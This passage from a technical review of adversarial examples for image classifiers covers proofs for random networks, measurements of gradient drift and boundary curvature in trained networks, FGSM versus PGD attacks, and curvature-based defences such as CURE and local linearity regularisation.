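Some limit on depth is unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues also showed that if a random ReLU network has at least d³ layers of a suitable width, then with a probability of at least 0.9 it gives nearly the same output for all inputs of length 1. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but it is useless as a classifier because it gives all these inputs the same answer. The outputs are so similar because each random ReLU layer makes different inputs more alike. Two perpendicular inputs start with a cosine similarity of 0, which rises to about 0.32 after one wide layer and about 0.49 after two. After enough layers, any two inputs become nearly indistinguishable.

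Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that for any fixed depth, one gradient step flips the network's answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the input dimension and the widths of all the layers grow. The proof sets no upper limit on width, so it also shows that exponentially wide networks aren't more robust than narrower ones, a possibility that earlier limits had left open. The activation function can be almost any continuous function that isn't constant, as long as its slope doesn't grow too fast.

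Montanari and Wu achieved this generality by proving less about the surroundings of x. They compare the outputs at the two ends of the step, rather than showing that the gradient is nearly constant in a ball. This is difficult because the step depends on the same random weights as the network. They therefore split each weight matrix into the part that determines the signals and the gradient at x, and a remainder that is still random. They can then calculate the distribution of the output at the new point and show that the linear approximation predicts this output well.

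This establishes near-linearity only along the gradient. FGSM usually steps in a different direction, so the result doesn't guarantee that its step works. When the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, the cosine between the two directions is about 0.80. If the gradient is nearly constant in a large enough ball, as Bartlett and colleagues proved, a sign step also works and needs to be only about 25% longer than a step along the gradient.

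### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of an image. A convolutional network therefore has much less randomness than a fully connected one of the same size, so the earlier proofs don't carry over directly.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) does not use linearity. One of its theorems covers odd activation functions, for which φ(−z) = −φ(z), such as the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The output of such a network changes sign when the input does, so among all rotated copies of an input, half get each answer. In a space of many dimensions, any region that contains half of these copies comes close to nearly all of them, so nearly every copy has an input with the other answer nearby.

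The argument places no limit on depth or width, but it doesn't show how to find the adversarial example. Daniely also proved a version for ReLU networks of fixed depth. In the worst case, both versions guarantee an adversarial example only within a distance of about ‖x‖ divided by the square root of the number of channels, not the number of pixels. With three colour channels, that distance is comparable to ‖x‖ itself, so the guarantee is very weak.

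Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, returned to the gradient and obtained both a much shorter distance and a method of attack. They consider networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, in which the number of channels doesn't grow too much from layer to layer. Their proof rests on three lemmas. Each holds with high probability, and the constants a and C don't depend on the size of the image:

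1. The output is bounded: |f(x)| ≤ a.
2. The gradient isn't too short: ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ C.
3. The gradient is nearly constant: at every point within a distance of 2a/C from x, it differs from ∇f(x) by at most C/3.

Suppose f(x) is positive, and the attacker takes one step of length 2a/‖∇f(x)‖ against the gradient. Since ‖∇f(x)‖ is at least C, the step is at most 2a/C long and stays in the region where the gradient is nearly constant. The linear approximation predicts that f falls by 2a. The gradient changes by at most a third of its length along the step, so f falls by at least 4a/3. Since f started at a or less, it ends at −a/3 or less, which flips the network's answer.

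The output is bounded because contributions with random signs largely cancel. The gradient keeps its length because each layer preserves at least a fixed share of it, provided enough units have reasonably steep slopes. The gradient stays nearly constant because it is spread over so many units that no single unit matters much. A step of fixed length can change the units' slopes by only a limited total amount, and the effect on the gradient approaches 0 as the number of positions grows. To make this rigorous, Daniely and Mehalel had to bound how much a random convolutional layer can stretch its input, which is the main technical part of their paper.

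The resulting step has length about ‖x‖/√N, where N is the number of values in the input (positions times channels). It works with probability at least 0.95. No theorem this general could give a much shorter distance, because even a random linear function usually requires a step of this order.

### Which theorems allow sigmoid units?

Daniely and Mehalel require an activation function φ whose slopes satisfy φ′(z)² + φ′(−z)² ≥ 2c² for every z and some fixed c > 0. At least one of the slopes at z and −z must then have an absolute value of at least c. A smoothed ReLU meets the condition because it is flat on only one side. The sigmoid fails it for every c because its slope approaches 0 in both directions, and is already about 0.0025 at 6 and −6.

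Three of the earlier papers do allow S-shaped hidden units:

| Year | Result | Activation functions | S-shaped units allowed? | Gradient shown to be nearly constant in a ball? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Daniely and Schacham | ReLU | No | No, only bounded below |
| 2021 | Bubeck and colleagues | Smooth functions; ReLU | Yes, with one hidden layer | Yes |
| 2021 | Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU | No | Yes |
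| 2022 | Montanari and Wu | Almost any continuous function | Yes, at any fixed depth | No, only along the step |
| 2025 | Daniely | Odd functions; ReLU | Yes, if odd | No |
| 2026 | Daniely and Mehalel | Smooth, not flat on both sides | No | Yes |

Bubeck and colleagues prove their result for activation functions that equal 0 at 0, but the sigmoid equals 0.5 there. Adding 0.5 to every hidden unit shifts the logit by a constant of typical size 0.5 and leaves the gradient unchanged, so a somewhat longer step makes up for the difference.

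These results don't cover networks whose hidden units saturate. In the first layer of these random networks, about 95% of the units receive a total between −2 and 2. The sigmoid's slope there is at least 0.105, compared with a maximum of 0.25, so most units are far from flat. Montanari and Wu point out that the scale of the input matters for this reason. In their example, the activation function is max(z − 1, 0) and the input is much shorter than √d, so every hidden unit is on the flat part and a small perturbation doesn't change the output.

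### From random to trained networks

The theorems describe what happens as networks become very large, and the constants in the proofs are enormous. For an ImageNet-sized input and one hidden layer, Bartlett and colleagues' proof assumes a width with more than 250 digits, even if an unspecified constant in the formula is only 1. For a 224 by 224 image, Daniely and Mehalel's probability bound for the gradient's length is above 0 only if every layer, including the input, has more than 2,300 channels. These figures reflect the methods of proof more than the networks, since Bubeck and colleagues saw the effect with about 50 inputs and 50 units. But because the proofs require such large sizes, none of these theorems guarantees an attack on a network of practical size.

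A larger gap is that the proofs assume random weights. The distance ‖x‖/√d arises because a random gradient is nearly perpendicular to any given input. Training fits the weights to images, so the gradient is no longer independent of them. Training also pushes the logits of those images away from 0. The attacker then needs a longer step unless the gradient grows as well, and the gradient can change more over a longer step.

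Little has been proved on this question for trained networks. Montanari and Wu mention a result about ReLU networks with one hidden layer that classify every training example correctly after training. These networks aren't robust if the number of training examples is at most about √d, where d is the input dimension. For ImageNet-sized inputs, that is about 388 images, but the usual ImageNet training set has more than a million. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks that start out nearly linear remain so after training.

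## How far does the approximation hold in trained networks, and what happens beyond it?

The theorems about random networks don't establish how trained networks behave, so researchers have measured it. Some compare the linear prediction with the true output, and others track how much the gradient changes along a step. Others run a single-gradient attack and a multi-gradient attack on the same network and measure how much better the second one does. The linear prediction is usually good for small perturbations and gets worse as they grow, but how small they must be varies widely between networks.

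### Why the error outgrows the prediction

The earlier bound on the remainder, ½M‖δ‖², applies when the gradient of f changes by at most M per unit of ℓ2 distance. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) derives it for a network's loss by writing the true change as an integral of the gradient along the step:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + tδ)·δ dt

The linear approximation uses ∇f(x) for the whole step. After a fraction t of the step, the gradient has changed by at most Mt‖δ‖, so using ∇f(x) there causes an error of at most Mt‖δ‖². Averaging this over t from 0 to 1 gives the bound ½M‖δ‖².

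If the attacker takes a step of length s along the gradient g, the linear approximation predicts that f rises by s‖g‖, and the true rise is at least s‖g‖ − ½Ms². The step is therefore certain to raise f if s is below 2‖g‖/M. A longer step may still raise f, but the bound no longer rules out a decrease.

M is hard to compute for a large trained network, and a ReLU network has no finite M because its gradient jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off. Researchers can instead measure how far the gradient moves from its starting value during the step. If the step follows the starting gradient and this change averages 20% of that gradient's length, the actual rise differs from the predicted rise by at most 20% of the prediction.

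### A step that goes too far

Take a classifier with two classes and two inputs, and let f be the wrong class's logit minus the right class's logit, so that the attack succeeds when f is above 0. Suppose that

f = −0.3 + 2x₁ − 5x₁² + 0.5x₂

and the original input is (0, 0). The gradient there is (2, 0.5). Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to (ε, ε), where the linear approximation predicts −0.3 + 2.5ε. The true value is 5ε² lower.

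| ε | Predicted f | True f | Does FGSM succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.10 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.3 | No |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 | No |

At ε = 0.5, f returns to its original value, so the attack achieves nothing. At ε = 0.6, the attack makes the classifier more confident in the right answer, and the loss falls from 0.55 to 0.44. FGSM succeeds only when ε is between 0.2 and 0.3.

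The problem comes entirely from x₁. Raising it helps the attacker up to 0.2 and hurts beyond that, but the turning point can't be detected from the gradient at the original input. PGD with steps of 0.1 reaches it after two steps, at (0.2, 0.2). The slope in x₁ is 0 there, so PGD then raises only x₂. With a budget of 0.6 it ends at (0.2, 0.6), where f is 0.2, the best result any perturbation within the budget can achieve.

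### Predicted and true thresholds

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) checked the linear prediction image by image. They used the ℓ2 version of FGSM, which moves along the gradient of the loss rather than the gradient's signs. Much as Balda and colleagues did, they divided the gap between the top logit and each other logit by the rate at which the linear approximation predicts the gap will close. The smallest result is the predicted perturbation size at which the answer changes.

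They then found the true threshold for every image in the MNIST test set. The predictions clustered closely around the true threshold where it was small and scattered more widely as it grew. This is expected from the remainder bound, since images with small thresholds need only short steps.

Cubuk and colleagues also measured how many images an attack fools as ε grows. They defined adversarial error as the accuracy on clean images minus the accuracy under attack. For small ε, this error grew roughly in proportion to ε raised to a power between 0.9 and 1.3, so doubling ε multiplied the error by about 1.9 to 2.5. They found this for FGSM and PGD, for networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for a linear model, and even for a network that had memorised randomly shuffled labels.

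Their explanation combines the linear prediction with the distribution of gaps between logits. If gaps shrink at a roughly similar speed for all images, an attack of size ε fools the images whose gap is below some multiple of ε. Gaps near 0 are about as common as slightly larger ones, so for small ε the number of fooled images is proportional to ε. Only the gap between the top two classes matters much, because in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with ε below 50 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 255), the second-ranked class was the first to overtake the top one.

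The proportional growth is weaker evidence for linearity than the thresholds, because it depends as much on how the gaps are distributed as on how the network responds. On ImageNet, Cubuk and colleagues also report it only for ε below 0.2 out of 255, which is less than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Even so, FGSM lowered the networks' accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points at ε = 0.2.

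At larger ε the adversarial error levelled off. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that a different mechanism takes over there, but their linear theory doesn't describe it. (The levelling-off is in the share of images fooled, which is a different matter from a single output flattening behind a sigmoid.)

### How far the gradient drifts

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, measured the gradient itself. They took one network for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-100, and moved each test image in 100 equal steps across the ℓ∞ budget, which was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-100. At each step they computed

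α = ‖∇N(x + v) − ∇N(x)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖

where N is the network and v is the movement so far. This is the quantity that the theorems about random networks require to be small.

Along random directions, α stayed very small on both datasets. Along the gradient, the direction an attacker would follow, each step changed the gradient very little, but the changes accumulated and α became clearly larger. It also varied much more from image to image. A test with random noise would therefore overstate how linear a network is under attack.

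The average α was nearly the same for the two datasets, although an ImageNet image has 49 times as many inputs. Melamed and colleagues see this as support for near-linearity because α did not grow with input size, but the support is modest. In the theorems α shrinks towards 0 as the input grows, and here it didn't, even though the ImageNet budget was only half as large. The two networks also have different designs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of input size.

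Melamed and colleagues also plotted the logits along the path from an image to its adversarial example, together with their linear approximation. The true curves weren't straight, but they closely resembled the predicted lines. The curves looked less linear for one image on which a strong standard attack had failed. Melamed and colleagues conjecture that networks are less linear around the images that are hardest to attack, and that these images cause much of the variation in α.

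### Choosing a target with the linear approximation

MALT, the attack in the paper's title, uses the linear approximation for a single decision: which wrong class to aim for. The usual choice is the class with the next-highest logit, but that class isn't always the closest. Suppose class A is 2 behind the top logit and the gradients of the two logits differ by a vector of length 1. Class B is 5 behind, but there the difference has length 5. The linear approximation puts the boundary with A at a distance of 2 and the boundary with B at a distance of 1, so B is the better target. MALT scores each class by this ratio:

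(top logit − class logit) / ‖difference between their gradients‖

DeepFool uses the same ratio but recomputes it after every step. MALT computes it once at the original image, for the 100 classes with the highest logits, and then uses APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, to target the nine classes with the smallest ratios. Computing the ratios once is enough only if the ranking stays approximately correct up to the boundary.

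Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and usually on a few more. On the ImageNet network with the best defence, accuracy was 59.84% under MALT and 59.90% under AutoAttack, a difference of about 3 images in 5,000. MALT's extra successes included one targeting the class with the 18th-highest logit and one targeting the class with the 52nd-highest, neither of which AutoAttack tries.

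When every attempt on an image fails, MALT needs 1,900 passes through the network and AutoAttack needs 9,727. In timed runs, MALT was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and about three and a half times as fast on CIFAR-100.

Most of this saving comes from leaving out three of AutoAttack's attacks, including a random search that uses no gradients and takes 5,000 passes. When Melamed and colleagues ran APGD with the usual choice of targets on the same ImageNet network, accuracy was 59.94%, so MALT's targeting rule accounts for a difference of about 5 images in 5,000. This fits Cubuk and colleagues' finding that the second-ranked class is nearly always the first to take over. The rule matters for a small number of images that are hard to attack, and for those the linear approximation gives useful information about low-ranked classes.

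All the networks in these experiments had gone through adversarial training, which tends to make networks more linear, so the results may not hold for ordinary ones.

### A theorem for networks after training

Melamed and colleagues also proved a result about trained networks with one hidden layer, assuming that all training images lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the input. As a rough example, the corner pixels in MNIST are almost always blank, so the digits don't use those dimensions.

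Each training step changes a hidden unit's weights by a combination of the training images. If no image extends outside the subspace, neither does any change to the weights, and the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting values. In those directions the trained network still behaves like a random one. Over a distance R, the perpendicular part of the gradient changes, with probability at least 1 − p, by at most

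20KR(√(log(m/p)/(d − ℓ)) + log(1/p)/m)

Here d is the number of inputs, ℓ the dimension of the subspace, m the number of hidden units, and K the rate at which the activation function's slope can change. The perpendicular part of the gradient also stays close to β in length, where β is the activation function's smallest slope. With enough unused dimensions and hidden units, the change is therefore small compared with the gradient.

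The guarantee is loose at realistic sizes. With 100,000 unused dimensions, 10,000 hidden units, K = 1, β = 0.5 and p = 0.05, it allows the perpendicular gradient to change by up to about 46% over a distance of 1. The theorem also requires training to leave the output weights fixed and β to be above 0, which excludes the ReLU and the sigmoid. It covers only directions that the training images never use. Attacks exist in those directions, but the theorem doesn't cover the directions in which the images differ from one another, where training has changed the weights.

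### How much do the boundaries bend?

A non-linear network can still have flat decision boundaries. For example, passing a linear score through a sigmoid curves the output but leaves the boundary flat. A boundary bends when the gradient of the difference between two logits changes direction along it. An attacker who finds the nearest point on a curved boundary therefore learns little about where the boundary lies further along.

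Paiton and colleagues measured this bending on CIFAR-10 for the same kind of network with and without adversarial training. At a point on the boundary, the surface bends in each direction like a circle of some radius, and the curvature is 1 divided by that radius. A boundary in a space of 3,072 inputs has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the surface. Paiton and colleagues computed them for 50 test images, at boundary points found by attacking each image. They then repeated the measurement within small subspaces, some made up of random directions and others of the perpendicular attack directions from their search for nearby boundaries.

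At every point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Curvature was notably larger in the attack subspaces than in the random ones. The boundary between a test image and an adversarial example also had a higher mean curvature than the boundary between two test images. Like the drift that Melamed and colleagues found, both results indicate that the network is least linear where attacks move the input.

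The boundaries of the adversarially trained network were flatter. The difference between the two networks was smaller in random subspaces, so measuring only along random directions would also have missed much of the effect of training. Changing the network's architecture made much less difference than changing how it was trained.

Paiton and colleagues also searched for the boundary in 100 random directions within each attack subspace, between the directions they had already tried. They could report only boundary points that were valid images, which they found in at least 40% of the directions for the ordinary network. Despite the bending, the boundary at those points was usually not much farther away than along the original directions, although in some cases it was considerably farther.

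### Many small steps against one large one

The remainder bound explains why PGD finds examples that FGSM misses. Suppose an attacker divides a path of length s into k equal steps and computes a new gradient before each. The linear prediction for each step is off by at most ½M(s/k)², so the errors over all k steps add up to at most ½Ms²/k. Taking ten steps instead of one reduces the bound on the total error to a tenth, but requires ten gradient computations.

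Better predictions are useful because the attacker can act on them. In the two-input example PGD stopped raising x₁ once it no longer helped.

Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, compared FGSM and 7-step PGD perturbations on a Swin transformer, an image classifier, adapted to photographs of 256 kinds of object. As ε grew, the directions of the two perturbations diverged, and FGSM raised the loss by less and less relative to PGD. At the usual budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, the two attacks were still similar.

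Adversarial training gives indirect evidence of how well the linear approximation holds. Zhao and Bagchi trained some networks on FGSM examples, which use one linear approximation per image, and others on PGD examples, which use seven, then attacked all of them with PGD. The networks trained on FGSM examples were on average only 0.39 percentage points less accurate under attack at 4/255, and 1.39 points less accurate at 8/255, so one approximation was evidently almost as good as seven. However, all of these networks had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet, and the results might not be as close for networks without that training.

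At a larger budget, the gap between FGSM and PGD can be wide. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes an MNIST classifier that compares each image with one typical example per digit. Its training penalised the network when small changes in the image caused large changes in its internal representation. The classifier read 98% of clean digits correctly, but at ε = 0.20 its accuracy fell to about 81% under FGSM and about 53% under PGD with 40 steps. The drop under FGSM was therefore a little over a third of the drop under PGD.

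For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the share was about three quarters at a budget of 8/255. The MNIST budget is more than six times as large, which probably explains part of the difference, but the networks and images also differ. Testing the MNIST classifier only with FGSM would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by at least 28 percentage points.

PGD is stronger than FGSM only if its steps can cover the perturbation budget. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers for cybersecurity data, reports that PGD was weaker than FGSM in the same researchers' earlier work, which used ten steps of 0.01. Those steps can move an input by at most 0.10 in total, whereas FGSM with ε = 0.30 moves it by 0.30 in one step. PGD grew steadily stronger as the researchers increased the step size, and it overtook FGSM at 0.05.

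In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) point out the same limit in their own training procedure, which also takes ten steps of 0.01 with a nominal budget of 0.3. For their final tests, they set the step to a fifth of ε so that ten steps could cross the whole permitted range.

### When a larger budget makes an attack less successful

An attacker with a budget of 8/255 may use any perturbation that a budget of 4/255 allows. The best possible attack therefore can't become less successful as the budget ε grows. If a network's measured accuracy rises with ε, the attack is missing adversarial examples.

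With FGSM, the likely cause is overshooting. FGSM always uses the full budget, so it tests only one point, at distance ε, and none closer. In the two-input example, it succeeded at ε = 0.25 and failed at ε = 0.5.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in networks trained on FGSM examples of one fixed size. Such training sometimes collapses within a few epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy under PGD drops to nearly 0, while accuracy under FGSM rises and can exceed accuracy on clean images. They attacked a collapsed network, trained at ε = 8/255, with FGSM at many sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 and was high again at 6/255.

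The network had learned to give the right answer at the distance from the original image where its training examples lay, but not at shorter distances. A full-size FGSM step could reach a point where the loss was lower than at the original image, while PGD found the errors closer in.

One remedy is to choose the step size from the curvature. Suppose the slope along the attack direction falls to a fraction v of its original value over a trial step of size α₀. If it keeps falling at the same rate, it reaches 0 at

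α₀ / (1 − v)

and going further lowers the loss. In the two-input example the slope along the FGSM direction is 2.5 at the start and 1.5 after a step of 0.1, so v is 0.6 and the formula gives 0.25, exactly where f is highest. Teymourian and colleagues use a rule of this form, with v averaged over recent batches of images and an upper limit on the step. Training with it avoided the collapse in their experiments.

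An even simpler remedy, for someone who only wants to test a network, is to compute the gradient at the original image once, try several perturbation sizes up to the budget along the same direction, and keep the most harmful. One gradient is enough because it doesn't depend on ε. This finds cases of overshooting with little extra computation, but it can't find examples that require a change of direction.

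PGD searches inside the budget as well as at its edge, so a rise in accuracy under PGD as the budget grows needs another explanation. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports such a rise in a network that classifies bubbles on voters' ballots as filled or empty. Under APGD with the standard loss, the network's accuracy fell to 0 at ε = 64/255 and then rose to 45.3% at 255/255. At 255/255 the attacker can replace any image with any other, including a filled bubble with an empty one, so the true accuracy under attack must be 0.

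When the difference between the two logits replaced the standard loss, accuracy was 0 at both budgets. The network and the permitted perturbations were the same, so the 45.3% accuracy was due to a failure of the attack. The researchers attribute this failure to gradients of the standard loss being computed badly when the network is extremely confident, which smaller steps alone wouldn't fix.

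## Is too much linearity the cause of adversarial examples?

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that near-linearity makes adversarial examples easy to find, because a single gradient is enough to locate them. The evidence so far mostly supports this for small perturbations. They also claimed that near-linearity makes networks vulnerable in the first place, so a less linear network would be harder to fool. Later work mostly contradicts this second claim. When researchers trained networks to have a more linear loss, the networks became harder to fool.

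### The evidence from RBF networks

A linear score keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of the weights, so a linear classifier can be extremely confident about inputs that look nothing like its training images. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, the probability given by each output unit falls exponentially with a weighted squared distance between the input and a central point μ. The network therefore gives every class a low probability when the input is far from every centre.

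Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a shallow RBF network on MNIST digits, using FGSM with ε = 0.25. It misread 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. For the maxout network, that confidence was 97.6%. (A confidence of 1.2% is possible with ten classes because the RBF probabilities needn't add up to 1.)

They also gave the classifiers pure noise, which belongs to no class, and counted any probability above 0.5 as a mistake. The maxout network made a mistake on 98.35% of these inputs, the shallow softmax classifier on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none.

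A model that loses confidence when it is fooled is useful if low-confidence answers can be discarded. But the RBF network still misread more than half of the attacked digits, so the result is weaker evidence that non-linearity prevents errors. FGSM relies on the linear approximation, so it may also have missed worse perturbations of such a curved model. RBF units also generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks with quadratic units, but every one that was curved enough to resist attack had a high training error. They concluded that there is a trade-off between making networks easy to train and making them hard to fool.

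Another of their results fits less well with the causal claim. After training on a mixture of clean and FGSM examples, a maxout network misclassified only 17.9% of FGSM examples, although it still consisted of piecewise linear units. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that a network with a hidden layer can be nearly constant around each training image and still produce different outputs for different images, which a purely linear model can't do. A nearly constant function is also nearly linear, with a slope close to 0. The network therefore didn't need to become less linear around its training images to resist FGSM examples.

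### A linear classifier without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the argument that many small changes add up. They pointed out that if the added pixels and weights resemble the existing ones, the score w·x and the attack's effect w·δ grow in proportion as the number of inputs n increases, so the attack's effect relative to the score stays the same.

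To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels per side and trained a linear classifier at each size. To fool the classifier on 99% of the digits, they needed an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and about 31 for the large ones. Dividing each by the square root of the number of pixels gives about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The changes were therefore just as visible in the large images, even though those had 51 times as many pixels.

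Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the opposite for deep networks, which became more vulnerable as the CIFAR-10 images were enlarged. The difference probably comes from how well the weights match the images. If they match, the products wᵢxᵢ tend to have the same sign, and the score grows in proportion to n, as the attack's effect does. If the weights are unrelated to the images, the products partly cancel and the score grows only like √n, more slowly than the attack's effect. Tanay and Griffin's weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, so they matched the images well.

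They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach its boundary, an attacker must turn the right half mid-grey, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes.

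In the earlier 10,000-input example, the weights had an ℓ1 norm of 100. If each of the 5,000 pixels on the right has a weight of 0.02, this classifier's weights have the same norm, so a given ε moves both logits equally far. But the logit of a black or white half is 50 away from the boundary, compared with 2.5 in the earlier example, so the attacker needs ε = 0.5 instead of 0.025. Both classifiers are exactly linear, but they differ in the size of the gap that the attacker has to close, relative to the slope. This is also consistent with Cubuk and colleagues' measurements, in which small gaps between logits were important.

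Tanay and Griffin acknowledge that their problem is very artificial, but it is still a counterexample to the idea that linearity and many inputs are enough to produce adversarial examples.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples exist when a classifier's decision boundary lies close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. A boundary can separate the classes well within that part and still pass very close to it.

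Suppose one class has x₁ = 1, the other has x₁ = −1, and x₂ never differs from 0 by more than 0.001 in either class. Consider two linear classifiers:

- The score x₁ has its boundary at a distance of 1 from both classes.
- The score x₁ + 10x₂ classifies all the same data correctly, because 10x₂ is never larger than 0.01. But from the point (1, 0), its boundary is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, away.

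Adding the useless input x₂ with a large weight makes the classifier about ten times as easy to fool without reducing its accuracy. The attacker mostly changes x₂, by roughly 100 times its normal variation, but such a change could still be too small for a person to notice in a picture.

Tanay and Griffin measure this tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average image. Its weights point from one class average to the other. When another classifier's boundary passes about midway between the averages, Tanay and Griffin define the strength of that classifier's adversarial examples as the angle between its weights and the nearest-centroid weights. In the example, this angle is 0° for the first score and about 84° for the second.

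They also calculated that a large tilt can have little effect on accuracy. If the data have a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the classification of only 0.2% of images. In their experiments, strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) kept a linear classifier close to the nearest-centroid classifier. With very weak regularisation, the boundary tilted and the classifier overfitted its training data.

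Their mathematics covers linear classifiers, so applying it to deep networks is an extrapolation. Melamed and colleagues prove something similar for networks with one hidden layer, where the gradient keeps a random part in directions along which the training images don't vary. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt. In its experiments, training against stronger attacks brought adversarial examples closer to the set of natural images, as one would expect if the boundary no longer ran alongside that set.

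### Making the loss more linear

If excessive linearity caused adversarial examples, making a network more linear should make it easier to fool. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found the reverse. They took a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples. They then measured the curvature of its loss at 100 test images, by comparing gradients a short distance apart. The extra training had greatly reduced the curvature. (Paiton and colleagues later found that adversarial training also flattens decision boundaries.)

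The network's accuracy under attack at a budget of 4/255 changed as follows:

| | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After the extra training | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

The extra training made the network much harder to fool, but it also made an attack using one gradient nearly as effective as an attack using 20. Recomputing the gradient lowered accuracy by another 37.8 percentage points before the training, and by only 4.1 afterwards. Linearity makes the adversarial examples that exist easy to find, as Goodfellow and colleagues claimed, but the more linear network had far fewer of them within the budget.

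Adversarial training could have helped for some other reason, with lower curvature as a by-product. To check, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks without any adversarial examples and added a penalty on curvature to the loss. They called the method CURE. Its penalty is

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² / h²

where ℓ is the loss, z is a direction and h is a short distance. The penalty is large if the gradient changes quickly along z. Averaging over random directions would have wasted most of the effort, because the loss curves strongly in only a few. They therefore chose z along the gradient, where curvature tends to be high.

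With perturbations of up to 8/255, a 20-step PGD attack reduced an ordinary ResNet-18 to 0% accuracy. Under the same attack, accuracy was 36.3% after training with CURE, which penalises curvature, and 43.7% after adversarial training. For a larger network, the figures were 41.4% and 45.8%. Penalising curvature alone therefore achieved more than four fifths of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, which is good evidence that lower curvature is a cause of robustness.

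Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the error of the linear approximation directly. They defined

γ = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)·δ|

where the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the budget. This is the largest error that the linear approximation makes anywhere the attacker may go. They measured it on CIFAR-10 networks trained against PGD with different numbers of steps. After training against one or two steps, γ was around 10, which is enormous for a loss that is about 2.3 when a network guesses at random among ten classes. After training against four or more steps, γ was around 0.1.

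The definition of γ immediately gives a bound on the damage:

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |∇ℓ(x)·δ| + γ

An attack can change the loss by at most the amount that the slope predicts plus the error in that prediction. Qin and colleagues' method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), trains the network to keep both terms small. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Take a few gradient steps to search for the perturbation δ* at which the linear approximation is most wrong.
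2. Minimise ℓ(x) + λγ + μ|∇ℓ(x)·δ*|, where γ is the error found at δ*, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties.

On ImageNet, training with LLR was five times as fast as adversarial training, because its search needed fewer steps. The resulting network classified 47% of images correctly under a strong attack with perturbations of up to 4/255, the best result at the time.

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was more accurate than the LLR network under the weakest attack (56.8% against 54.2%) but less accurate under the strongest (48.8% against 51.1%). The LLR network, which is more linear, lost less accuracy between the two attacks, so the weak attack gave a better estimate of its true robustness than of the adversarially trained network's. These results are from 2019, and robust accuracy has risen since. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*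 lists a 2023 network with 71.07% at the same budget of 8/255.

### Slope, curvature and the choice of function

These results conflict with the 2014 explanation partly because "linear" is used to describe both slope and curvature. Slope determines how much a step changes the output, and curvature determines how well the slope predicts that change. A function with no curvature can be steep or flat.

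Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked out how the two combine. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the answer changes, let ‖g‖ be the length of the loss gradient, and let ν be the largest curvature, the fastest rate at which the slope increases in any direction. Suppose that the loss is quadratic near the image and that the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature. The shortest successful perturbation then has length

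(‖g‖/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

As ν approaches 0, this becomes c/‖g‖, the linear prediction. With c = 1, it gives these distances:

| Slope ‖g‖ | Curvature ν | Distance predicted from the slope | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 0.68 |

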